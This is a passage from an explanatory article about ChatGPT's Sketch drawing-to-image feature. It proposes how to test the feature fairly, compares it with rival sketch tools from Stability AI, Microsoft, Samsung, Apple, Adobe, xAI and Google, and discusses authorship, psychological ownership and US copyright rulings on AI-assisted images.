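Despite these weaknesses, the tests show that Sketch can turn an amateur's drawing into a polished picture, since one honest example is enough to establish that. They leave open how often it succeeds, how much of the drawing it keeps, and whether the user would have got an equally good picture by typing a sentence.

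### What a fair test would look like

TechRadar's *I compared ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Google's Nano Banana 2* included a simple blind test of the previous model. A couple of friends looked at pictures from both systems after being told that only one had been digitally altered, and they consistently took ChatGPT's picture for the real one. Hiding the source was sensible because people who know which company made a picture may judge it differently. But the friends judged only realism, and a test of Sketch also has to check whether the picture matches the drawing and what the person had in mind.

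Forty people who don't draw professionally could each make three drawings on a phone. Before drawing, each person would write down five features that the finished picture should have, such as "the sofa is under the window". Testers could then check the picture against the list, and people would find it harder to change their minds about what they wanted after seeing an attractive picture.

The drawings should include difficult subjects as well as easy ones, with 24 in each of five groups:

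| Subject | Example | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| One animal or object | A cat looking over its shoulder | Pose and position |
| A room | A bedroom seen from the door | Relative sizes of the furniture |
| A garment | A coat with one short sleeve | Whether unusual features survive |
| Overlapping objects | A dog behind a bicycle | Which object is in front |
| A sign | A shop sign with three words | Spelling and placement |

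For each drawing, ChatGPT would receive three requests: the drawing with a short prompt, the same prompt without the drawing, and a longer written description. Comparing the first two would show what the drawing adds. The person would get as much time to write the description as the drawing took, to test Barlow's suggestion that some ideas are quicker to draw than to describe.

The testers would send each request four times, each in a new chat, which makes 120 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 pictures. They would use the same account and chat model throughout. They would also mix the three kinds of request together, so that if OpenAI changed the image model halfway through, the change would affect all three about equally.

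Sixty other people would rate 120 pictures each, so every picture would get five ratings. Each rater would first see a picture alone and score its realism from 1 to 5. The rater would then see the drawing beside it and separately score how well the picture keeps the drawn shapes and positions and how well it shows the intended subject. Nobody would tell the raters whether ChatGPT had received the drawing.

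It may seem easier to collect 12 drawings and run each one 40 times, but the number of drawings matters more than the number of runs. Leaving aside disagreement between raters, the uncertainty of an average score is approximately

standard error = √(a²/n + b²/(nm))

Here n is the number of drawings and m is the number of runs for each. a measures how much scores vary between drawings, and b measures how much they vary between runs of the same drawing. Suppose a is 0.8 points and b is 0.6. With 12 drawings and 40 runs each, the standard error is 0.23 points. With 120 drawings and four runs each, it is 0.08. Both tests use 480 pictures, but the second has a smaller error because repeated runs of one drawing reveal little about how other drawings would score.

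Repeated runs are still useful because they show how reliable the tool is. If three of four pictures show the sofa under the window and the fourth shows it in the middle of the room, a user should expect to try more than once.

For each drawing, the person who made it could compare two unlabeled pictures in random order, one made with the drawing and one from the short prompt alone, and choose the one that better matches what they had in mind. If the drawing made no difference, each kind of picture would win about half of the 120 choices, usually within 9 percentage points. A win rate above 59% for the pictures made with drawings would therefore be good evidence that the drawing helps. The margin should be a little wider in practice, because three choices by the same person aren't fully independent. Within one subject group of only 24 choices, the margin would be about 20 points, enough to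 detect a large difference but not a small one.

The same pictures could settle whether Sketch has a noise problem of its own. The testers would pick an area that ought to be smooth, such as a plain wall, and make a blurred copy of it. With I for the brightness of each pixel and B for its brightness in the blurred copy, they would calculate

noise = √(average of (I − B)²)

Blurring a picture removes fine grain but keeps gradual changes in light, so the difference between the original and the blurred copy is mostly grain. If this difference were larger in pictures made from drawings than in pictures made from prompts alone, the drawings would be part of the cause. The testers would have to compare similar walls, because plaster has a real texture that the formula would count as noise.

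A journalist could do a smaller version in an afternoon or two. For each of 20 drawings, they could send the same prompt twice with the drawing and twice without it, then have two colleagues rate the 80 pictures without knowing which were made from a drawing. The journalist could then publish all 80, including the failures.

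## How Sketch compares with rival drawing tools

Nobody seems to have published a test that gave the same drawing to Sketch and its rivals. The nearest thing is VIBE, a benchmark of visual instructions, in which Google's Nano Banana models were better at finishing a sketch than OpenAI's GPT-image-1. But VIBE tested the image models without the apps people draw in, and it didn't include Images 2.5. A TechRadar reviewer preferred Images 2.0 to Google's Nano Banana 2, but the review compared them as general image generators, so it is weak evidence of how well they handle drawings.

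There is therefore no sound basis for ranking the tools by picture quality. Users can still compare how they work and what they cost, where the differences are large.

### Stable Doodle

Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, released Stable Doodle, a tool with much the same purpose, more than three years before Sketch. gToon (2023) shared the news on the art site Renderosity on 13 July 2023 in *Stability AI releases Stable Doodle, a sketch-to-image tool*. Stable Doodle was part of Clipdrop, an image-editing service that Stability AI had bought earlier that year.

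In Stable Doodle, the user drew black lines on a blank canvas, wrote a prompt, chose one of 14 styles, from photography to origami, and clicked a button. According to Stability AI's *Clipdrop Launches Stable Doodle*, the image model was Stable Diffusion XL, which received the drawing's outlines through T2I-Adapter. Stability AI has been more open about its method than any other company in this comparison.

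People could try Stable Doodle without an account, up to a daily limit. SlashGear's *Stable Doodle AI Wants To Turn Your Rough Sketches Into Real Art* reported that a paid tier was faster and that users could download each picture at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels with a watermark. SlashGear got three pictures per drawing, while other testers got four.

Gizmodo's *Stable Doodle Turns Your Dumbest Scribbles Into Off-Putting AI Art* describes the most informative early test. The reporter drew a tree surrounded by stumps, with a creature living in a small hollow in the trunk. The prompt mentioned the tree, the stumps and winter, but not the hollow or the creature. About half of the generated pictures included the hollow, and none included the creature.

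The prompt didn't mention the hollow or the creature, which made this a better test than most. The model could have drawn the tree and stumps from the words alone. The hollow probably came from the drawing, though old trees often have hollows and the model may have added one or two itself. The creature was only a few small lines, and the model apparently didn't recognise them as an animal without a word in the prompt to explain them.

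Text prompts could also lead to errors. Stable Doodle turned a scribbled duck on a lake into a good picture, but when Gizmodo added to the prompt that the duck was smoking a cigarette, the model put lumps of steaming coal in the duck's beak.

Other reporters were happier. In Laptop Mag's *Free AI tool transforms your ugly sketches into masterpieces*, Kimberly Gedeon used a laptop trackpad to draw her boss and asked for an action film poster. She loved one of the four results. Her prompt also described her boss's red headphones, dimples and bun, so it's hard to tell how much the model took from the drawing.

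DIY Photography's *Turn your doodles into “photos” with StabilityAI’s latest AI tool* reports mixed results. A flock of birds over a city at sunset came out well, but a castle with two towers, a wall, a river around it and a forest behind it didn't. The castle scene has several parts that must be in the right places, whereas a flock still looks like a flock if every bird moves a little. Stability AI had warned that accuracy could vary with the complexity of the scene.

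In February 2024, seven months after Stable Doodle launched, the marketing software company Jasper announced that it had bought Clipdrop (Jasper, 2024). Clipdrop's web page for the tool, *Stable Doodle*, still describes SDXL 0.9, a preview version from the summer of 2023, as Stability AI's most advanced Stable Diffusion model. The tool may still work, but there is little sign that anyone is developing it.

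### Paint Cocreator

Stable Doodle and Sketch show a picture only after the user finishes drawing, whereas Cocreator, a feature of Microsoft Paint, makes pictures while the user is still drawing.

When Microsoft introduced Cocreator in late 2023, it accepted only text, according to TweakTown's *Windows 11 Paint app's new AI superpowers require a Copilot+ PC*. The drawing version came with a new class of computers, the Copilot+ PCs. Pureinfotech's *How to use Cocreator AI to create digital artwork on Paint* gives their Windows release date as 18 June 2024.

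In Microsoft Paint, users open a side pane, type a prompt such as "a cat in a garden", and draw with a mouse or stylus, according to Microsoft's support page. The generated picture appears in the pane and changes as they draw. If the model renders the cat's tail as a fifth leg, the user can see the mistake immediately and redraw the tail. In Sketch, the user would see that mistake only after sending the drawing and waiting for the picture.

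A Creativity slider controls how closely the picture follows the drawing. The higher the setting, the more the model invents. Microsoft advises people to use the colours they want in the result, draw with broad strokes and fill as much of the canvas as they can.

This advice would make sense if Cocreator used something like SDEdit, which has trouble with thin lines and white paper. The slider would then set the amount of noise. Microsoft doesn't name the method on the page, so this is a guess.

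A Digital Trends editor who saw Cocreator at an event was impressed by how responsive the slider was and how quickly the pictures appeared. The article says the slider can "improve or worsen the image quality", which is misleading. If Microsoft's description is right, a low setting keeps the picture closer to the drawing, so it may look worse if the drawing is bad.

Cocreator is also the only tool in this comparison that clearly makes its pictures on the user's device. It uses a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for AI calculations. Tom's Hardware reported that the NPU had to perform at least 40 trillion operations per second and that suitable computers started at $1,099. But Microsoft doesn't limit the number of pictures, since the user's computer generates them.

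Users have to be online and signed in to a Microsoft account to use Cocreator, because Microsoft runs its checks for harmful content on its own servers. The company says it doesn't store the drawings or the generated images, but it does collect prompts and information that identifies the user and the device. Microsoft still documents Cocreator as a current feature of Windows 11.

### The tools built into phones

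Samsung announced Sketch to Image at its Galaxy Unpacked event in July 2024. The feature was part of Drawing Assist and, as Dataconomy (2024) reported, first came to two folding phones, the Galaxy Z Fold6 and Z Flip6. Android Central's *How to use Sketch to Image on a Samsung Galaxy phone* praises the results, saying the feature turned "wiggly lines into beautiful artwork", but the article is mainly instructions.

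Samsung later brought the tool to more phones and tablets. Android Central's *How to use AI Drawing Assist on the Samsung Galaxy S25* says it is also built into Samsung's Notes and Gallery apps. By April 2026, Samsung had renamed Drawing Assist to Creative studio, where people can start from a sketch, a photo or text.

According to Samsung, the user opens Creative studio from a panel at the edge of the screen, chooses Sketch, draws something and taps Done. The user then chooses a style and an aspect ratio and taps Generate. Adding text is optional, which saves typing, but the model may then have to work out what the drawing shows from the lines alone. A long rectangle with two smaller ones on top could be a sofa, a bed or a bus.

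Samsung lets users adjust how closely the picture follows the drawing. The setting is in the phone's Settings menu, several taps from the canvas, so it suits people who want to choose one level and keep it. Trying three levels on the same drawing would be tedious.

Samsung's tool needs a network connection because it sends the drawing to a server, though Samsung says it doesn't store the drawing. Samsung also puts a visible watermark on saved pictures, whereas OpenAI's marks are invisible to the eye.

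Apple's equivalent is Image Wand, which the company released with iOS 18.2 and iPadOS 18.2 on 11 December 2024, as Gadget Hacks noted. According to MacRumors, it was the only one of the update's three image features that accepted a drawing. The user draws in the Notes app and circles the drawing with the tool. If the user circles an empty space instead, Image Wand makes a picture based on the words and images nearby.

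Cult of Mac's *How to use Image Wand in Apple Notes* (April 2025) described Image Wand's pictures as not "exactly state of the art", but suggested they might be a marginal improvement for someone who draws even worse.

Apple has since overhauled the system that verdict describes. PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026) reported in June that Image Playground, Apple's main image app, would get a new model that can make photorealistic pictures. The model runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests. According to MacRumors' *iPadOS 27*, Image Wand can now turn a rough sketch into a photorealistic picture, so it most likely uses the same model.

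Apple's current version saves everything that went into a picture, including the sketch and the descriptions. According to the *iPhone User Guide*, users can tap a finished picture to see these elements, then change or remove one, or add another. Someone who likes the drawing but not the word "castle" can change only the word. Sketch users can ask for changes in the chat, but OpenAI doesn't explain how to return to the original drawing on the canvas.

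Image Wand works on iPhones and iPads that support Apple's AI features. The oldest iPhones that support them are the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max. Apple limits how many pictures people can make each day, but people who pay for iCloud+ storage get a higher limit.

### Adobe Firefly

Adobe's tool is for people who already have a drawing. In March 2024, Adobe added the Structure setting to Firefly, its image generator. The setting copies the layout of an uploaded picture. According to Adobe, users can turn a sketch into an image by opening the Text to Image tool and either choosing Sketch to Image or uploading the drawing under Structure. They can adjust sliders for strength and style before clicking Generate.

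Adobe explains the method only in general terms, saying that the software analyses the composition, lines and shapes, and generative AI fills in the rest. Adobe also isn't entirely clear about whether users have to write a prompt. In one place it tells them to enter one "if needed", but in another it lists this as an ordinary step.

Adobe's main attraction for professionals may be its training data. Adobe says it uses licensed pictures from Adobe Stock and public-domain material so that customers can use the results commercially. OpenAI describes a broader range of training data, which includes material from the public internet. A business worried about copyright may care more about this difference than about a slightly better picture, but "commercially safe" is Adobe's own description and doesn't rule out a dispute over a particular image.

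Firefly includes a limited number of free credits, and paid plans include more. The largest picture it produces from a sketch is 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. At 300 dots per inch, that makes a print about 17 centimetres square.

### Grok has the closest equivalent

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a blank canvas in the chat well before ChatGPT did. On 16 May 2025, TestingCatalog, a site that reports on upcoming software features, wrote that a "Sketchpad" was about to arrive in Grok's web version. The site noted that ChatGPT and Gemini users had to upload their drawings instead.

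xAI released the canvas soon afterwards under the name "Draw a sketch". LatestLY's *Grok New Feature Update* reported that people could use their sketches to generate images, and that the option was in the same menu as those for uploading files.

Before OpenAI released Sketch, Crookes's *How to turn sketches into images using Grok* described Grok's drawing tool. The user clicks the attachment icon in the message box and chooses "Draw a sketch", which opens a blank canvas with a toolbar underneath. After the user draws with a mouse or trackpad and selects Done, Grok attaches the sketch to the message box. The user then adds a prompt, which can be as short as "as a cartoon". Grok returns a couple of pictures to choose from, and the user can ask for changes in the chat.

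Someone who has used Grok's canvas would find little to learn in Sketch apart from the menu. Crookes made much the same case for both tools in his guides, recommending drawing as an alternative to long prompts. His later guide to Sketch, written for Tom's Guide, opens with the same saying about a picture being worth a thousand words.

The drawing tools differ slightly. Grok has a slider for pen width and buttons for undo, redo and starting again, and the user can draw in black, white, yellow, red, green or blue. Crookes doesn't mention an eraser, but painting over a line in white should have the same effect on a white canvas. OpenAI lists an eraser for Sketch but no choice of line width. Varying the width is useful when drawing a room, for example, where thick lines could show the walls and thin ones the furniture.

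ChatGPT fills in a prompt after the user confirms the drawing, whereas in Grok, as Crookes describes it, the user writes one. A ready-made prompt is convenient if the user only wants to see what happens. Having users write their own may produce better results, because it encourages them to say what they have drawn.

Grok's two pictures also show immediately which parts of the drawing are ambiguous to the model. If one has a dog and the other a sheep, the user knows to name the animal. In Sketch, the user could get the same information by sending the drawing again.

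ChatGPT offers more ways to correct a picture than Grok does. Grok users can refine the picture with further prompts, according to Crookes. ChatGPT users can do this too, but they can also comment on a single object or brush over something to remove it. These editing tools work on any picture in ChatGPT, so the advantage is not specific to Sketch.

The two companies also seem to have had different uses in mind. OpenAI presents Sketch as a way to make a finished image. TestingCatalog expected Grok's canvas to help with diagrams and with exploring ideas, and Social Media Today described it as another way to explain to the chatbot what you mean. For example, a student could draw a triangle, mark two angles and ask Grok for the third angle rather than for a picture.

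It isn't clear how closely Grok's pictures follow the drawing. TestingCatalog reported that the canvas passes the sketch to Grok as an image, which the chatbot interprets. Grok's image generator might receive the sketch itself or, like DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in 2023, only a written description of it. Crookes explains the steps but doesn't judge how well the results matched the drawing. A user could test this by drawing something in an unusual position and leaving the position out of the prompt.

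### Gemini lets people draw on pictures

Google's Gemini chatbot also has a drawing tool called Sketch. On 18 December 2025, Google announced that people could draw or write on images in the Gemini app. According to Chrome Unboxed, selecting an image added to a prompt opens a "Mark up" editor, and Sketch is one of its two main tools. Users can draw on the image, highlight part of it or point something out, such as car wheels they want to change.

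Gemini's Sketch starts from an existing picture, whereas ChatGPT's starts from a blank canvas. In March 2026, Gemini's editor still worked only on pictures users had attached. Android Authority's *Gemini could soon make editing Nano Banana images a breeze* (2026) reported that Google was preparing to extend it to pictures generated in Gemini.

A Gemini user asked for a blank canvas as well, in a post on Google's developer forum, *[Feature Request] Integrated In-Chat Drawing Scratchpad/Sketchboard to Enhance Visual Communication*. The user complained about having to leave Gemini, draw in another app, save the file and upload it, and suggested a "Draw" icon beside the message box that would open a canvas with a pen, an eraser and basic colours. OpenAI later built something close to this.

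Gemini can still make a picture from a drawing if the user uploads one. According to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, users can upload an image and ask the image model, Nano Banana 2, to edit it, or upload several images and ask for a new one. They may also be able to attach a plain white image and use it as a blank canvas in the Mark up editor, although Google doesn't suggest this.

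Gemini also has Canvas, a workspace for documents and code. *スケッチからWEBアプリ生成！Gemini「Canvas」活用法* (石井, 2026), a Japanese guide from November, shows how to use it to turn a hand-drawn design into a working web app. The user draws the app's screen, photographs the drawing, uploads the photo and asks Gemini to write the code. So even with Canvas, the drawing starts outside Gemini. A rectangle labelled "Send" becomes a button that people can click, whereas an image model would only produce a picture of one.

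### The tools side by side

In the table, "none mentioned" means that neither the maker nor the reviewers describe such a feature, so it may still exist.

| Tool | Where one draws | Text required? | Updates while drawing? | Strength setting? | Revision in conversation? | Price | Runs on the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch (OpenAI) | Canvas in ChatGPT | ChatGPT fills in a prompt | No | None mentioned | Yes | Free plan includes the image model | No |
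| Grok (xAI) | Canvas in the chat | Prompt is one of the steps | No | None mentioned | Yes | No separate charge mentioned | No |
| Gemini (Google) | On an attached picture | Prompt goes with the marks | No | None mentioned | Yes | Free and paid plans | No |
| Stable Doodle (Clipdrop) | Canvas on a website or in an app | Yes | No | None mentioned | No, but users can change the prompt or style | At launch, free up to a daily limit, with a faster paid tier | No |
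| Cocreator (Microsoft) | Paint | Yes | Yes | Creativity slider | No, but users can change the prompt or drawing | No charge per picture, but needs a Copilot+ PC | Yes, with online safety checks |
| Creative studio (Samsung) | Canvas on a Galaxy device | No | No | Yes, in Settings | No, but users can add text and generate again | No charge mentioned, but needs a Galaxy device | No |
| Image Wand (Apple) | Notes | Apparently not | No | None mentioned | No, but users can edit the saved elements | Free up to a daily limit, higher with iCloud+ | Most likely not |
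| Firefly (Adobe) | In another program or on paper | Unclear | No | Strength slider | No, but users can change the prompt or use an editor | Limited free credits, then paid plans | No |

The three chatbots let users revise a picture in conversation, but none has a known setting for how closely the picture follows the drawing. A ChatGPT user has to ask for a closer match in words. The tools from Microsoft, Samsung and Adobe, which aren't chatbots, have a slider or other setting for this.

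A slider is quick, and people can move it without knowing how to describe the problem, but it applies to the whole picture. In a chat, the user can ask the model to keep a well-drawn house and correct only the horse beside it, though the model may not do exactly that.

### Someone doodling on a phone

For casual doodles, the choice of tool will depend mostly on which phone someone has. Image Wand works only on recent Apple devices and Creative studio only on Samsung's. Sketch is in the ChatGPT app, so people with other phones can use it too. Grok's canvas may be less suitable, since TestingCatalog described it as a web feature and Crookes' instructions are for a mouse or trackpad.

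People who dislike typing may prefer Samsung's tool, because they can go straight from the drawing to a list of styles. ChatGPT's ready-made prompt requires almost as little effort. Image Wand is convenient for a doodle in a shopping list or lecture notes, because the drawing and the picture are already in the note.

A fingertip hides the spot where the line is going, so small details are hard to draw in any of these apps. Samsung's Ultra phones come with a stylus, the S Pen, which helps. On other phones, it's easier to draw one large object than a scene with six small ones. If the doodle has to include something tiny, such as a creature in a hollow tree, the prompt should mention it too.

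None of these tools is much use without internet access. Most also limit how many pictures a user can make, which could matter to someone who wants to try the same doodle in 20 styles. Samsung's tool puts a visible watermark in the corner of the picture.

### A designer who needs exact outlines

A designer who has drawn a handbag with a curved handle may want to see it in brown leather. If the tool straightens the handle or widens the bag, the picture shows a different product.

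Firefly looks like the best of these tools to try first. The designer can upload an accurate drawing made with professional software instead of redrawing the bag with a finger. Firefly's strength slider is also made for this problem, and Adobe's promises about training data may reassure a client. Cocreator has a similar slider and sets no limit on attempts, but Microsoft designed it for drawings made directly in Paint.

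Adobe doesn't publish measurements of how closely the results follow the drawn lines, even at the highest setting. The designer can check by placing the original drawing over the finished picture at half transparency. Wherever the outlines differ, a double line will appear. Repeating this at three or four settings would show whether the slider offers enough control for this kind of product.

A designer comfortable with installing open models could also use ControlNet, which has a separate input for outlines. It takes more work to set up, but the designer can control the outline's influence with an exact number and reuse that number for every bag in a collection.

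Sketch is more useful earlier in the process, when the designer has ten ideas for a handle and wants a quick impression of each. If the designer already has an accurate drawing, it makes more sense to upload it to ChatGPT and ask the model to preserve the layout and proportions. With any of these tools, a manufacturer should still work from the designer's original drawing.

### A parent with a child's drawing

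A blank canvas is the wrong starting point for a parent who wants to turn a child's drawing into a finished picture. The drawing usually already exists on paper, so the parent would have to copy it, and an adult's copy is likely to lose some of what makes the drawing the child's. For example, the adult may correct arms that grow out of the head or a dog with the wrong number of legs.

If a drawing is on paper, it's better to photograph the page and upload it. Tom's Guide's *This viral ChatGPT trick turned my kids’ doodles into stunningly real images* describes doing this with ChatGPT. It says the project was more fun than expected and the children asked for lifelike versions of all their drawings.

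Gemini, Grok, Firefly and Samsung's Creative studio also accept existing pictures. Gizmodo found that Stable Doodle didn't let people import paper sketches at launch. Apple describes Image Wand as a tool for sketches made in Notes, so it suits a child who draws on an iPad better than one who draws on paper.

The parent should photograph the page from directly above, in even light, because a slanted photo changes the proportions and the model could mistake a shadow for part of the drawing. The prompt should say which oddities to keep. The child can help by explaining, for example, that the purple shape is a dragon and has five eyes on purpose.

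If a child wants to draw on a screen, Cocreator may be the most entertaining option because the picture changes with every stroke. Microsoft acknowledges that its filters can miss things, so a parent should sit nearby. It recommends its Family Safety app for restricting children's use of these features. Apple lets parents block image creation in Screen Time and recommends realistic images only for people aged 18 and over. Google doesn't let users under 18 edit images in Gemini, so a parent has to make the picture there.

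Children often write their name on a drawing, and sometimes their school or age. A parent can cover these with a strip of paper before taking the photo, which keeps them out of the uploaded file and stops the image model from copying the letters.

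## Whether drawing first makes the picture the user's own

If ChatGPT turns a child's drawing of a five-eyed dragon into a polished painting, the child may feel that they made the painting or that they only ordered it. OpenAI hopes for something closer to the first. Adele Li, its product lead on images, told Axios that Sketch and the templates were meant to make people more engaged in creation, "rather than them being a passive force". She wanted users to "express their own individualism".

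Li was describing an aim, and OpenAI has published no data on whether people who use Sketch feel more involved. But someone who draws a cat plainly does more than someone who types "a cat", so the part about engagement is easy to accept. It's harder to show that the picture expresses the user. Li didn't spell out an argument for this, but it would probably go as follows:

1. A drawing contains choices that a prompt leaves to the model.
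2. The model keeps those choices in the finished picture.
3. A picture that keeps a person's choices expresses that person.

The argument doesn't work for templates. Someone who picks "Poster" accepts a ready-made format and fills in the details, so OpenAI has already made some of the choices.

### The choices in a drawing

Anyone who draws a cat has to choose its position, size and direction, which someone typing a prompt may never think about. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) notes that people may struggle to explain what they want without specialised vocabulary. A person can, however, draw a cat seen from slightly above without knowing what illustrators call that view.

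Some lines are accidents, though, and if the cat's ear is bent because the user's finger slipped, keeping the bend doesn't preserve a choice. A good prompt can also contain choices that a doodle lacks, such as the season or the mood. This matters less for Sketch because the user can add those choices to ChatGPT's ready-made prompt.

It is less certain that the model keeps the choices, since how much of a drawing survives varies with the subject and the prompt.

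### Who supplies the rest

Even if every line of the sketch survives, the model supplies nearly all the visible detail. The U.S. Copyright Office gives an example in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so Gemini filled them in, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time.

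Some commenters to the Office thought that choosing among such pictures could not make anyone an author. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel. The law professor Daniel Gervais imagined someone searching a gallery for a painting of an elephant at sunset, who wouldn't become the painter by finding one that fit the idea.

Someone who drew the elephant first has done more than Gervais's visitor, because the drawing helped determine how the finished picture looks. The amount of detail is also a poor measure of a person's contribution. A camera records every feather of a bird, and the Office still regards the photographer as the author, mainly because of choices such as the angle, location and exposure. But those feathers were already there, while an image model invents the detail it adds. If a user draws only the outline of a cat, that includes the fur, the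 light and the expression on the cat's face, which may be what people notice first.

A Sketch user is more like a client who gives an illustrator a rough sketch than like a photographer. The Office cites a 2019 case, *Sullivan v. Flora*, in which a company gave an illustrator rough outlines, sketches, and suggestions on colour and style. An appeals court upheld the jury's finding that this didn't make the company a joint author of the illustrations. By that standard, a Sketch user may have composed the picture, but it would be an exaggeration to say the user made all of it.

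This also limits how much Sketch can help with another of Li's goals, ending the idea of a single AI style. "I don't want to be able to see ChatGPT in the world," she told Axios. Different drawings should lead to more varied compositions. But much of what makes a picture look AI-made is its lighting, texture and finish, which a rough outline does little to change. The user would have to ask for a particular style in the prompt.

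### The artists whose work trained the models

In the same article, Axios noted that image generators learned from the work of real artists, "usually without consent or compensation". Artists now compete with systems built partly on creative work that nobody paid for. The reporter is an enthusiastic user who has made soccer cards for a son's team and colouring pages for parties, but has also heard "strong pushback" from friends.

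Axios presented Li's remark as the other side of the story, but the remark doesn't address this objection. An illustrator whose pictures are in the training data gains nothing if the user draws the cat before ChatGPT paints it. A defender of the technology could point out that human artists also learn from pictures they never paid for, but a human artist can't then produce pictures for millions of customers at once.

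Consent is also a separate issue from how much the user contributed. Training a model only on licensed and public-domain pictures, as Adobe says it did with Firefly, would largely answer the objection about consent, but the user would still have supplied only the outline. Both issues bear on the claim about individualism, because any skill visible in the finished picture's brushwork comes from what the model learned from other people's art.

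No illustrator seems to have published a detailed verdict on Sketch. According to *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, hobbyists may welcome image generators, while professionals such as illustrators and animators worry about losing skills, automation and "shifting creative authority". Sketch could add to the worry about authority. A café owner with a rough idea for a sign once needed an illustrator to interpret it, and the illustrator could argue for a better idea. Now the owner can send a drawing to ChatGPT, which involves the owner more, as Li hoped, but leaves out the illustrator.

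### Whether the picture feels like the user's own

Psychologists call the feeling that something is "mine" psychological ownership. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), it can come from feeling in control of the thing, knowing it well and putting effort or thought into it. Drawing a living room involves more of all three than typing "a living room". *Vibe Interventions* also suggests that people's sense of agency may depend on seeing that their input changed the result. Sketch may have an advantage here because users can compare their drawing with the picture and see what came from them.

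Nobody seems to have compared how much people feel they own pictures they made by drawing and pictures they made by typing. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) says that research on the ownership of AI-generated content "remains limited". It also cites evidence that people feel less ownership of creative content, such as poems, than of technical content, such as emails. If this extends to pictures, people would tend to feel less ownership of what they make with Sketch than of technical content.

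A user study in *SketchFlex* (2025) comes closest to comparing drawing with text. SketchFlex lets people sketch regions of a picture, recommends prompts and refines the sketch. Participants compared it with a text-only system and with a simpler system that had the same sketching but no prompt recommendations or refinement. They rated SketchFlex significantly higher than both for image quality, cohesiveness and how well the result matched their intention.

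The result offers only limited support for OpenAI's claim that a drawing can bring the picture closer to what the user has in mind. SketchFlex also beat the simpler sketching system, so at least part of its advantage came from the software's help. The ratings also don't measure ownership, since users can be delighted with how well a picture matches their idea without feeling that they made it.

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) did ask about ownership, in a November study of a system that gives people more control before the AI produces anything. They could refine the prompt, adjust attributes and answer clarifying questions. Eight people took part, though only seven answered some of the questions:

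| What participants rated | Average | Spread between people |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 | 0.84 |
| Sense of control | 3.89 | 0.69 |
| Sense of ownership | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Sense of authorship | 2.75 | 1.13 |

People can apparently feel in control of a process without feeling like the author of the result. Some participants felt more ownership of their ideas than of the finished work, and one complained that the AI "inserted itself into my creativity". A Sketch user might likewise feel that the idea and layout are theirs but the picture is ChatGPT's. But with only eight participants and such widely spread ratings, the true average for ownership could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 4.5.

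*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they wrote longer prompts, probably because adding details took more thought and effort. Drawing also takes effort, so it may have a similar effect. But if effort is the reason, someone who spends two minutes on a careful prompt might feel just as much ownership as someone who spends two minutes on a drawing.

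*Vibe Interventions* cites another experiment with text, in which people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but not when the AI personalised it. This finding is encouraging for Sketch, but less so for templates, where users mostly personalise a format.

Researchers would also have to ask about ownership and authorship separately. In earlier studies of writing, people who felt little ownership of an AI-written message still didn't name the AI as its author. So a user who posts a Sketch picture with the words "look what I made" may not feel that it is entirely theirs.

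A fair test of Sketch could include both questions and have each person rate one picture they made by drawing and one they made by typing. If the differences between people's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a test with about 70 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point.

### What US copyright law protects

Under US copyright law, AI output can be protected only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, according to the Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Effort and a feeling of ownership aren't enough. Prompts alone don't meet the standard either, because the U.S. Copyright Office regards them as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, even if someone has revised them hundreds of times.

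The Office treats a person's own drawing differently, calling it an expressive input because part of it can remain visible in the result. Its main example is *Rose Enigma*, a picture by the artist Kris Kashtanova with a registration dated March 2023. Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand and gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head.

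The Office found several parts of the drawing clearly perceptible in the output: the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova gave up claim to what the AI added, including the realistic, three-dimensional look of the nose, lips and rosebuds and the light and shadow in the background. The Office limited the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible" in the picture and separable from the rest.

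In December 2023, the Office's review board turned down a picture called *Suryast*. The applicant had taken a photograph and used an AI program to apply the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to it. The photograph was also a person's own work, but the Office didn't find it clearly visible in the output.

The two decisions suggest that copyright could cover the outline, pose and position of a cat drawn in Sketch if they are still recognisable in the finished image, but not the fur or lighting that ChatGPT adds. When people who can't draw let ChatGPT correct more of their lines, the picture may look better, but they can claim less of it as their own. Prompting the model to keep the drawn shapes may therefore help with copyright as well as layout.

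The bent ear could count too, even though it was a slip. In a 1951 case about engravings, a court suggested that an artist could adopt a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder. The Office doesn't extend this idea to accidents in the AI's output, so keeping an unexpected moon behind the cat doesn't make the user its author.

Some drawings, such as a rectangle for a sofa and a circle for a table, may lack even the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted. The court held that the builder had contributed ideas and was not an author of the finished drawings. This is compatible with *Rose Enigma*, because the builder claimed authorship of drawings that someone else had made, whereas Kashtanova claimed only the hand-drawn part. A rough room layout in Sketch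 is probably closer to the builder's thumbnail than to Kashtanova's drawing.

Users can add to their claim after the picture is finished. The Office says that tools for changing selected regions, unlike prompts alone, can give people control over individual elements, though it judges each case separately. It also accepts that people can own an arrangement of AI pictures. In its decision on the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it protected the selection and layout of the images and text, but not the AI-generated images themselves. A parent who wrote a story around a series of dragon pictures could claim the book in the same way.

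### Rulings since the report

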